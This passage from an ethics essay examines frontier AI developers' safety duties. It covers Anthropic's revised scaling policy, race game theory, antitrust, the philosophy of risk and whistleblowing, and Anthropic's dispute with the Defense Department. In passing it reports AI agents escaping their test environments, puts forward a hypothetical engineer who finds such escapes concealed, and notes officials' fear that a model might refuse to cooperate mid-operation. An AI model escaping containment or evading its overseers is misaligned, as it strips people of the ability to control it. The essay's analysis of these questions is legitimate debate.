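The argument holds only if Anthropic's competitors would carry on without it and its absence would do more harm than its own next model. Neither is certain. A pause by a leading developer might persuade governments or competitors that the danger was real. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal and might have prompted action, whereas a report that admits an unacceptable risk while justifying a release would not have the same effect. Anthropic's participation may also speed up the race. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models'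 ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Anthropic profits if it concludes that the world needs it to continue. The conclusion may still be true, but the profit is a good reason to want somebody else to check it.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last because they think honesty is better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow in practice.

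They are right about honesty, but Anthropic had other options. It could have promised to pause for a fixed period and to resume only if an independent body confirmed that competitors were going ahead with weaker safeguards. In November 2026 it delayed a major training run by at least six weeks, so it could evidently pause for some time. The argument about a less safe world is a good reason not to promise to stop indefinitely, whatever others do, but a much weaker reason to remove in advance any general duty to stop.

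### Can a company promise what it may revise at will?

Contract lawyers call a promise illusory if it leaves the promisor free to do as it likes, as in "I will sell you my car if I feel like it". Mowshowitz takes a similar view of version 3.0, calling it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

This is true of what Anthropic will do in future years, but the policy does restrict how the company may change it. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed. It would therefore break its own policy if it ignored a rule today and amended it next month, although California's statute seems to allow that. A company that follows such a procedure has committed itself to being open about its rules, which has some value even if the company promises little about their content.

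But a company that can change a threshold as its models approach it is asking for a lot of trust. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. In April and July 2026, it revised the threshold for AI that automates research. That threshold requires, roughly, that AI progress has doubled in speed and that automation is a plausible cause. The July revision clarified that Anthropic would not count a model as reaching the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it so much that overall progress was no faster.

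Anthropic gave a reason for each of these changes, and the reasons may be good. METR's estimate does not show that Anthropic has reached the threshold, because the estimate and the threshold measure different things. But outsiders would trust the definition more easily if Anthropic had settled it well before its progress seemed to double. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written news item from Sweden, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November, just before its shares began trading.

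Public goals can work without being promises. Anthropic's policy now includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of targets that the company says are not "hard commitments". One target was to build an internal system that could find ways round Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. However, better testing also helps Anthropic sell a reliable product. A public goal is less likely to be enough when meeting it would hurt the company, as a pause would.

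### Two versions of the race

Anthropic's argument about its rivals could apply to two different situations, which call for different remedies. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back a dangerous model without knowing what the other will do. In the first table, each does best if both hold back. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Assurance problem | B holds back | B races |
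|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that B holds back. On average, A gets 4*p* by holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* by racing. Holding back is better if 4*p* > 1 + 2*p*, or *p* > ½. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will hold back, it expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.2 from racing. At 40%, it expects 1.6 from holding back and 1.8 from racing, so it races, although it would prefer that both held back.

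The second table is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer that races alone does best, perhaps because it captures the whole market.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A gets 3*p* by holding back and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, by racing. Racing is always better by 1, even if A is certain that B will hold back. Both developers race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

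In an assurance problem, good information may be enough, because each developer will want to stop if it can see that the other is likely to. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that sees this learns only that it has a chance to win by racing, so something else, such as a law, has to change the payoffs. A fine of 2 would reduce a racing developer's expected payoff to 3*p* − 1, and holding back would then always be better.

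Developers who say they would pause if others did are describing an assurance problem, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma, which would gain by continuing while others paused, would also want its rivals to believe it would pause. The payoffs may also depend on how long the pause lasts. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day it announced its six-week delay, so investors apparently did not think a short pause would ruin it, though they might react differently to a year-long one.

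### Who must go first?

Hobbes thought that without a government to enforce agreements, whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will perform after", because words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed. Whoever goes first is therefore at the other's mercy. On this view, Anthropic had no duty to stop alone in the hope that OpenAI would follow.

But Hobbes also held that once one side has done its part, the other acts unreasonably if it takes the benefit and breaks its word. And he thought that an agreement binds both sides if a power over them can enforce it. Congress already has such power over American developers. It could require all of them to stop at the same threshold, so that none would have to go first. No comparable power governs both American and Chinese developers.

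Hobbes's argument applies to exchanges of promises, and the early frameworks were not exchanges. Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause did not depend on OpenAI promising the same. Someone who promises without that condition has agreed to go first, and cannot later use the lack of a partner as an excuse.

Companies can reduce the risk of going first by taking small steps. Each could delay for a few weeks, check what the others have done, and then decide whether to continue.

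### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises his three steps. First, each frontier developer would give independent evaluators continuing access to verify its safety practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked development. Finally, democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian states where possible, even though their compliance would be hard to verify.

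Evaluators working inside a company could give outsiders the information that is missing in an assurance problem, such as whether the company had really stopped a training run. To reassure competitors, they would have to be free to report what they saw, and a company can end an arrangement it entered voluntarily. Evaluators alone could also do little about a prisoner's dilemma, because they could only report that a company was racing.

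Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

METR's November estimate is the clearest sign of progress since then. Anthropic invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff, and they reported a finding that was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown. Evaluators inside OpenAI would earn similar trust if they published something OpenAI would have preferred to keep private.

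On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out principles for legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary measures. WPXI reports that he wants the law to require embedded evaluators and testing, and to block models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, and will delay it further if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Amodei still calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

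Amodei said no particular incident led to the delay, though *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it came amid growing criticism from people in AI safety who were once the company's closest allies. The decision counts against the charge that dropping the pause commitment meant Anthropic would never pause. But the delay was Anthropic's choice and the company can reverse it, which shows what critics lost when it dropped that commitment in February.

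Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the AI industry should not regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race. A slowdown can benefit the leader if it keeps every company in its present position. This is a strong objection to letting Anthropic set the pace, but a weaker one to Amodei's proposals for legislation, which would give much of the power to public authorities. Amodei had already called in June for a government agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

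Governments were less receptive than Amodei's competitors. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the September essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

### The antitrust problem

The second step of the plan could break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their best models for six months, customers would have fewer products to choose from, and the companies might be able to charge more for their existing models.

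Developers who agreed with one another to slow down could not answer an antitrust challenge simply by saying that they were protecting the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and the engineers could not overrule that decision by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who claimed that racing was unsafe would be making much the same argument.

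The law leaves more room for other kinds of cooperation. Companies can usually share safety research or develop common tests, as long as they don't use this work to fix prices or shut out rivals. They can jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them down. Each can also delay a model on its own, as Anthropic did in November. A public offer to pause if others do is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has sometimes treated an invitation to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted it. Congress could remove most of the doubt by requiring the pause itself or by exempting narrowly defined safety agreements that a public authority supervises.

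Antitrust law therefore gives developers a real reason not to agree with each other to pause, but it does not prevent a developer from keeping a pause commitment it made alone.

### Notice, reasons and a substitute

To withdraw a commitment fairly, a developer should give notice while people can still act on it. Employees may want to object or leave, customers may want to choose another supplier, and legislators may want to reconsider a bill. The old rule should also continue to apply to any model the developer has already begun to train, so that the developer cannot drop a safeguard just when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day it took effect, which gave nobody time to respond. In its favour, the company made the change before reaching the levels at which it expected the old policy to become unworkable.

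A developer that weakens or withdraws a commitment should give reasons specific enough for outsiders to check, and should separate what it has learned since making the commitment from what it already knew then. Anthropic explained itself at length and admitted that parts of its original plan had failed. It was less clear about why competition should excuse the company in 2026 when competition had not stopped it from making the commitment in 2023.

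A substitute should serve the same purpose as the commitment it replaces. Anthropic offered Risk Reports as a substitute. In these reports, published every three to six months, it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks going ahead is justified. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and Williams and Freund consider them a real advance in transparency. Williams and Freund also note that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any report in which Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the ground that the model adds little to the existing risk. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an outside review.

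However, a company can describe a model's dangers in a Risk Report and still carry on, which a pause commitment was supposed to prevent. Anthropic can also weaken the reporting commitment that replaced the pause. Until July, it promised to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, and said it made the change because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

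The delay announced in November is a closer substitute, because it postpones training. But Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress to start. It could let the trust or an outside evaluator decide instead, using criteria published beforehand.

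## Do duties of safety override profit, law and loyalty?

A developer that has signed no pledge and published no safety framework can still wrong strangers by injuring them. But the worst harms people fear from AI may never happen, and philosophers have found it hard to explain when merely exposing someone to a risk is wrong.

### Toast and Russian roulette

In "Imposing Risks" (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson considered risks that never lead to harm. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of a man who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at his sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the neighbour never finds out, so he suffers neither injury nor fear, yet the man has obviously wronged him. The natural explanation is that people have a right not to be endangered by others, as well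 as a right not to be harmed by them.

If every risk violated somebody's rights, even making toast would wrong the neighbour, since there is a chance, perhaps one in billions, that it will start a fatal fire. Sune Holm discusses this "Paralysis Problem" in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*.

A right that covered only high risks would seem to permit too much. Suppose the man picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, and then plays the same game. The chance of killing his neighbour is now 1 in 600,000, but pulling the trigger for fun still seems outrageous. David McCarthy, following a suggestion of Thomson's, proposed that the difference lies in intention, because the roulette player means to impose a risk and the toast-maker only foresees one. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken and who plays the game because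 someone has offered him toast for it. He doesn't want to endanger anyone, but he is hardly better than the thrill-seeker. So an AI company can't clear itself just by saying that it never intended the danger. It has to show that what it offers in return is worth much more than a small convenience.

Smith thinks risk depends partly on what is normal. Roughly, the revolver firing needs no special explanation, but a fatal toaster fire does, because something must have gone abnormally wrong. Similarly, an AI agent's first escape from its test environment might need a special explanation. But if California is right that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, another escape would not be very surprising.

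Holm also examines the idea that people may sometimes infringe rights as long as they compensate the victims. That works for a broken window, but it works badly for a disaster that costs more than the developer owns, and not at all for one that leaves nobody to compensate.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a more useful test in "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003). He holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, and that others may override it only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Neighbours who make toast endanger each other about equally and all benefit, whereas the man with the revolver offers his neighbour nothing. Frontier AI falls between these cases. A farmer who never uses a chatbot would be as likely as an Anthropic shareholder to die in a global catastrophe, but so far he has gained much less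 from AI. Developers can answer that AI will bring him cheaper medicine, but on Hansson's view they would then need to show that he is likely to get it.

What someone knows, or should have known, also matters. Thomson imagined a woman who turns on her stove and, through a freak accident, causes her neighbour's death. Thomson thought the woman ought not to have caused the death but was permitted to turn on the stove, a combination that critics find hard to accept. John Oberdiek judges a risk by the evidence available beforehand. According to a review in Jotwell, he adds a duty to take reasonable care to investigate before acting. A developer that skips a test for dangerous capabilities therefore can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know what the test would have revealed.

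These philosophers disagree about a great deal, but they all hold that a company needs a good reason to endanger strangers. A frontier developer therefore has duties to find out what its models can do, to reduce the serious dangers it finds, and to have a justification for any danger that remains. It would have these duties even if it had never published a framework.

### Eight thousand deaths, two ways

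Suppose a factory releases a chemical that gives each of the world's 8 billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal disease, and a laboratory runs an experiment that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone at once. The expected number of deaths, which is the average over many repetitions, is 8,000 in both cases (8 billion × 0.000001).

The likely results are very different. The chemical will almost certainly kill between 7,700 and 8,300 people. The experiment will almost certainly kill nobody.

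| What the view looks at | Chemical | Experiment | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 | Neither |
| Each person's risk beforehand | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | Neither |
| Chance that somebody dies | Practically certain | 1 in a million | The chemical |
| Chance that humanity ends | Practically nil | 1 in a million | The experiment |

A view based only on expected deaths treats the two activities alike, and would allow either if it saved more than 8,000 lives in some other way. But expected harm can also include the loss of future lives. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between the smaller war and peace, because only the larger war would prevent all future generations from existing.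 If 80 billion people would otherwise live in the future, counting them raises the experiment's expected loss from 8,000 lives to 88,000. Some philosophers reply that people who never exist lose nothing.

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists disagree about how to assess objections to risk. Johann Frick argues for judging many risks by each person's prospects beforehand. Each person can then object to the chemical only because it carries a one-in-a-million risk, and a modest benefit to everyone might outweigh that objection. Others, including Sophia Reibetanz, argue that because somebody will die, that person can object to losing their life, not just to a small risk of losing it, even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

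Both approaches have awkward results. If only the size of each person's risk matters, a polluter can make his conduct acceptable by endangering more people. McCarthy imagined a man choosing whether to dump poison in a pond, where it would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of harming his one neighbour, or in a river, where it would have a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. A rule against high individual risks might forbid the pond and allow the river, despite the 63% chance that the river would harm somebody. But if the certainty that someone will die is decisive, a government could hardly build a motorway. That approach also favours the experiment over the chemical, because the experiment will probably leave nobody with a complaint.

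Most people would find that last verdict hard to accept, and they can reject it without counting future generations. Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people value depends on their expecting humanity to outlive them. A woman who dies of the chemical still leaves children, friends and perhaps unfinished work that others can carry on. The experiment could take all of these as well as her life. She therefore has more reason to object to the experiment beforehand, even though her chance of dying is the same.

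Safety frameworks deal with both widespread harms and unlikely catastrophes. If a model helps thousands of criminals, a regulator can count the victims, so the public can find out whether the safeguards are working. But people can learn very little about a small chance of losing control of AI altogether from several years in which it doesn't happen.

### What developers say about the danger

In their lawsuit, the advocacy groups quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly", which is far above one in a million. WPXI quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who compares the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. The chance of death with a six-chamber revolver is about 17%, which is lower than Amodei's figure.

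The comparison needs care, however, because Amodei's estimate was of things going "really, really badly," which would presumably include a permanent dictatorship as well as everyone dying. The estimate also covers AI as a whole, and Anthropic's next model might add only a little to that risk or even reduce it. The figure is one well-informed man's degree of belief, and nobody can check it against past cases as an insurer checks the risk of fire.

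Even a tiny share of such a risk could be serious. Suppose that only a tenth of Amodei's bad futures involve extinction, and that a single model accounts for a thousandth of that danger. The model would then have a 0.0025% chance of killing everyone, or 200,000 expected deaths. These fractions are invented, but an executive who believes something like them needs a very good reason to go ahead. He still needs one if other people think his estimate is absurd, unless they have given him grounds for changing it.

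His reason might be that holding back also leads to deaths. About 60 million people die every year, many from diseases that AI might help to cure. Suppose a year's delay would cause 600,000 deaths by postponing treatments. The delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 600,000 ÷ 8 billion, or about 1 in 13,000. A reduction of 1 in 1,000 would save 8 million expected lives, but a reduction of one in a million would save only 8,000, far fewer than the delay would lose. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and less careful rivals might go ahead anyway.

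The argument for hurrying AI development because of its benefits is serious, but it treats endangering people and failing to rescue them as equivalent. Under medical ethics, a researcher may not secretly give strangers an experimental drug, even if the trial would save more people than it killed by speeding up a cure. A patient dying of cancer may reasonably want AI companies to hurry, but she can accept the risk only for herself. Delay also usually postpones the benefits of AI, whereas extinction would end them permanently.

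A company can't ask 8 billion people for consent. The nearest substitute is a decision by public authorities who answer to some of them, as when a legislature permits cars and sets speed limits. WPXI reported that 64% of Americans in a September AP-NORC poll said AI was developing "too fast". A poll lacks the authority of a vote, and Americans are a small minority of the people at risk, but the result makes it hard for developers to claim that the public has tacitly consented.

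### Does morality always win?

People who call a duty moral often mean that it overrides anything that conflicts with it. They may mean that morality always gives people their strongest reasons, that it usually does, or only that standards against doing serious harm outrank self-interest.

Suppose a woman has promised to water a neighbour's plants this afternoon, and a film director unexpectedly offers her an audition at the same time. If moral reasons always override other reasons, she may go only if it is morally permissible to break the promise. If they usually do, she might have good enough reason to go even though it would be slightly wrong. The claim about serious harm rules out seriously harming the other actors to get the part, but it doesn't settle whether she may break her promise.

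The British philosopher R. M. Hare made the boldest claim, that moral principles by their nature override all others. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he described a man who thinks that magenta cushions should never go on scarlet sofas, but whose wife gives him a magenta cushion for his scarlet sofa. He can put it there to please her and still think the colours clash. Hare thought that a moral principle can't be set aside like this. The person has to change it or add an exception, and must accept the same exception for everyone in a similar position. A chief executive who thinks that developers must contain dangerous models, except when a launch is urgent, would have to accept that exception for her competitors, even if their models put her own children at risk.

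Hare's test identifies people who make special rules for themselves. It is less helpful for answering someone who asks why she should put moral principles first, because Hare's answer depends partly on how he uses the word "moral".

In *Human Morality* (1992), Scheffler doubts that philosophers have established that morality is overriding, which he takes to mean that it can never be rational to knowingly do what morality forbids. But he also thinks that morality is more moderate than many of them suppose. It leaves people plenty of room to pursue their own lives, so it conflicts with their interests less often. How often it does so depends partly on social institutions. For example, if a law made every developer run the same safety test, a careful company would no longer lose customers by running it.

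### Foot's objection from etiquette

Philippa Foot's "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972) is the best-known challenge to morality's special authority. Immanuel Kant had distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which apply only to people who want a particular thing, from categorical ones, which apply to everyone whatever they want. "Take the 9.15" is hypothetical because it is good advice only for someone who wants to reach London by noon, while "Do not kill" is categorical. Many philosophers thought that being categorical gave moral demands an authority that other demands lack.

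Foot replied that etiquette makes unconditional demands too. Its rules say that people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, and this applies even to a guest who thinks the rule is silly. But nobody concludes from this that he has a reason to follow it. Foot asked what more there is to morality's unconditional demands. She suggested that people may feel they have to do what morality requires only because they were brought up strictly. She concluded that a man who rejects morality may be a villain without being irrational.

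One could reply, with Southwood, that the rule about invitations, unlike the rule against killing, rests on a custom. But Foot could still ask why an indifferent person must care about the victim.

John McDowell answered Foot in 1978 that a kind person who properly sees that someone is in pain already has a reason to help, without needing a separate desire to do so. Considerations on the other side may not count for her at all. Stephen Darwall argued in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) that it would be odd to blame someone for an act and add that he had perfectly good reason to do it, so people who blame wrongdoers must believe that the wrongdoers had conclusive reason to act otherwise. The argument is persuasive about what people believe when they blame, though those beliefs could be mistaken. Foot later abandoned her conclusion, and in *Natural Goodness* (2001) she treated acting justly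 as part of acting rationally, whatever a person wants.

Foot's early view is less damaging to safety duties than it looks. She compared moral people to volunteers who have joined together to fight injustice, and noted that the citizens of Leningrad held out through the siege without worrying that their devotion to the city was contingent. The leaders of frontier AI companies say they care about keeping the public safe. If they mean it, they have reason to do so even on this view. She would have had no argument to move an executive who did not care, but legislatures provide penalties for such people.

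The claim that morality always overrides other considerations therefore remains unproven, but little in the debate about AI depends on it. Critics of a company that recklessly endangers the public for profit need only hold that standards against serious harm outrank self-interest. Foot's guest with the invitation is no counterexample to that, since his bad manners endanger nobody.

### Safety against shareholders' returns

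Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The buyers can fairly expect the directors not to waste their money. Directors owe them both loyalty and skill, so when directors give up profit, they must consider those duties as well as resist their own greed.

Shareholders can't authorise directors to do what the shareholders themselves have no right to do. If it would be wrong for a woman to endanger her neighbours for money, it would also be wrong for her to hire a manager to do it. Even Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, added that business must follow the basic rules of society, including those of ethical custom. Company law also gives directors considerable freedom to hold back a dangerous product.

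Some reductions in risk are not worth their cost. Suppose a delay would cost a company $2 billion and cut the chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people from 1% to 0.5%. The delay would save five expected lives at $400 million each. American regulators generally value each expected life saved at around $13 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost, so by their standard the company could reasonably go ahead. If the accident could kill a million people, the same delay would save 5,000 expected lives at $400,000 each, and refusing it would be indefensible.

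Cost therefore matters in deciding which risks are unjustified. But if a board weighs the cost and still finds a risk unjustified, poor quarterly results can't then be a reason to approve the launch, because the board has already taken the money into account.

### Loyalty against disclosure

Suppose an engineer finds records showing that her company's agents have repeatedly escaped from their test environment, while the company tells customers on its website that they can't. She has signed a confidentiality agreement, likes her colleagues and owns shares in the company. Professional codes and whistleblower statutes may guide or protect her, but she also has to decide how much weight to give loyalty.

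Ronald Duska goes too far when he argues that employees owe a company no loyalty at all. He reasons that loyalty belongs in relationships where people make sacrifices for each other, and that a company keeps its staff only while they are useful. The engineer did promise to keep secrets, and her colleagues may have made real sacrifices for her. But a promise of confidentiality exists to protect legitimate secrets, such as the design of a model, and she could hardly have promised to help deceive people about a danger to their lives.

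Under the business ethicist Richard De George's criteria, she may go public if the product threatens serious harm and she has reported it to her superior and exhausted the company's internal procedures. She must do so if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer, and good reason to think that disclosure will prevent the harm. Michael Davis, who wrote about the Challenger engineers, objected that whistleblowers seldom know whether they will prevent anything, and often speak only after the damage is done. He based the duty on complicity instead, arguing that if the engineer's own work helped to produce the false assurance, staying silent makes her part of the wrong.

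Davis's account fits the case better. An engineer who helped to test the agents has a stronger duty to correct the record than a colleague who overheard the story in the canteen, even if both have equally good evidence. De George's conditions still give a sensible order in which to act, since a regulator can investigate a security flaw without telling criminals how to exploit it.

Loyalty also rarely requires silence about matters of public principle. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, in its lawsuit against the Department of Defense. They did so "in their personal capacities", according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The filing doesn't seem to have betrayed anyone, though it may have embarrassed their employers.

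### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The lawsuit arose from two restrictions on how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which were in a contractual usage policy separate from the company's safety framework. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that in the autumn of 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

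Anthropic said that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. On 26 February 2026 he announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

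Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no supplier would have a veto over his department. Officials feared that Anthropic's model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues on democratic grounds that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the American people.

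Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February and said that if Anthropic refused, he would either exclude it as a national security risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude because it was essential to national security. He chose to exclude it. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. In March he designated it a "supply chain risk" under two statutes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that no domestic company had ever received that label under the statute at issue in its case.

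The courts have disagreed about whether the government could do this. On 27 August the Californian court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The judge noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic despite describing it as a saboteur, and that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The majority also held that a company can be a supply chain risk without hostile intent, whereas the dissenting judge thought the statute required malice.

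Anthropic therefore remains excluded from the department's contracts, though the California court's injunction still blocks the wider ban. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing.

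None of this settles whether Anthropic was morally right to refuse, since a government may be entitled to drop a supplier even if the supplier's scruples are admirable. Anthropic broke no law by refusing, because it was turning down a contract. It says that its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but no court has confirmed that figure.

The two restrictions also deserve separate treatment. When Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, it was no more trying to command the army than a carmaker that warns the army its trucks' brakes will fail on steep hills. Anthropic knew a great deal about the model's faults, and the people at risk had no say. But the department also tests models, and its own results could eventually answer the objection about reliability. Surveillance is different, because the danger is that Claude would do the job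 well. Anthropic has no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should give up for security, and Congress has a much better claim to decide. But a company can decline to take part in something it thinks wrong without claiming the right to decide for everyone.

Critics may say that the refusal achieved nothing, because OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day the government cut ties with Anthropic. Bernard Williams considered a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them, and if he refuses, it will go to someone who would pursue the work more eagerly. Williams thought that George's convictions matter to what he should do, and that he isn't merely a means of producing the best result. Developers who keep building dangerous models because their rivals would do it anyway are making the argument George resists,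 that refusing is pointless if someone else will do the work. It would be odd for a company to rely on that argument when racing to build better models but dismiss it when dealing with the Pentagon, unless it could show that taking part reduces the danger only in the first case.

The conflict with the law would have been much sharper if Hegseth had carried out his other threat, because a valid order to supply Claude without restrictions would have legally required Anthropic to do what it thought wrong. Citizens of a democracy have strong reasons to obey laws they dislike, and a company with Anthropic's money and lawyers has less excuse than most for ignoring a court. Anthropic could have complied under protest while it challenged the order. If it lost, it would have had a better case for still refusing to allow use in autonomous weapons, where an unreliable model might kill the wrong people,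 than for refusing to allow surveillance that Congress had authorised and judges supervised.
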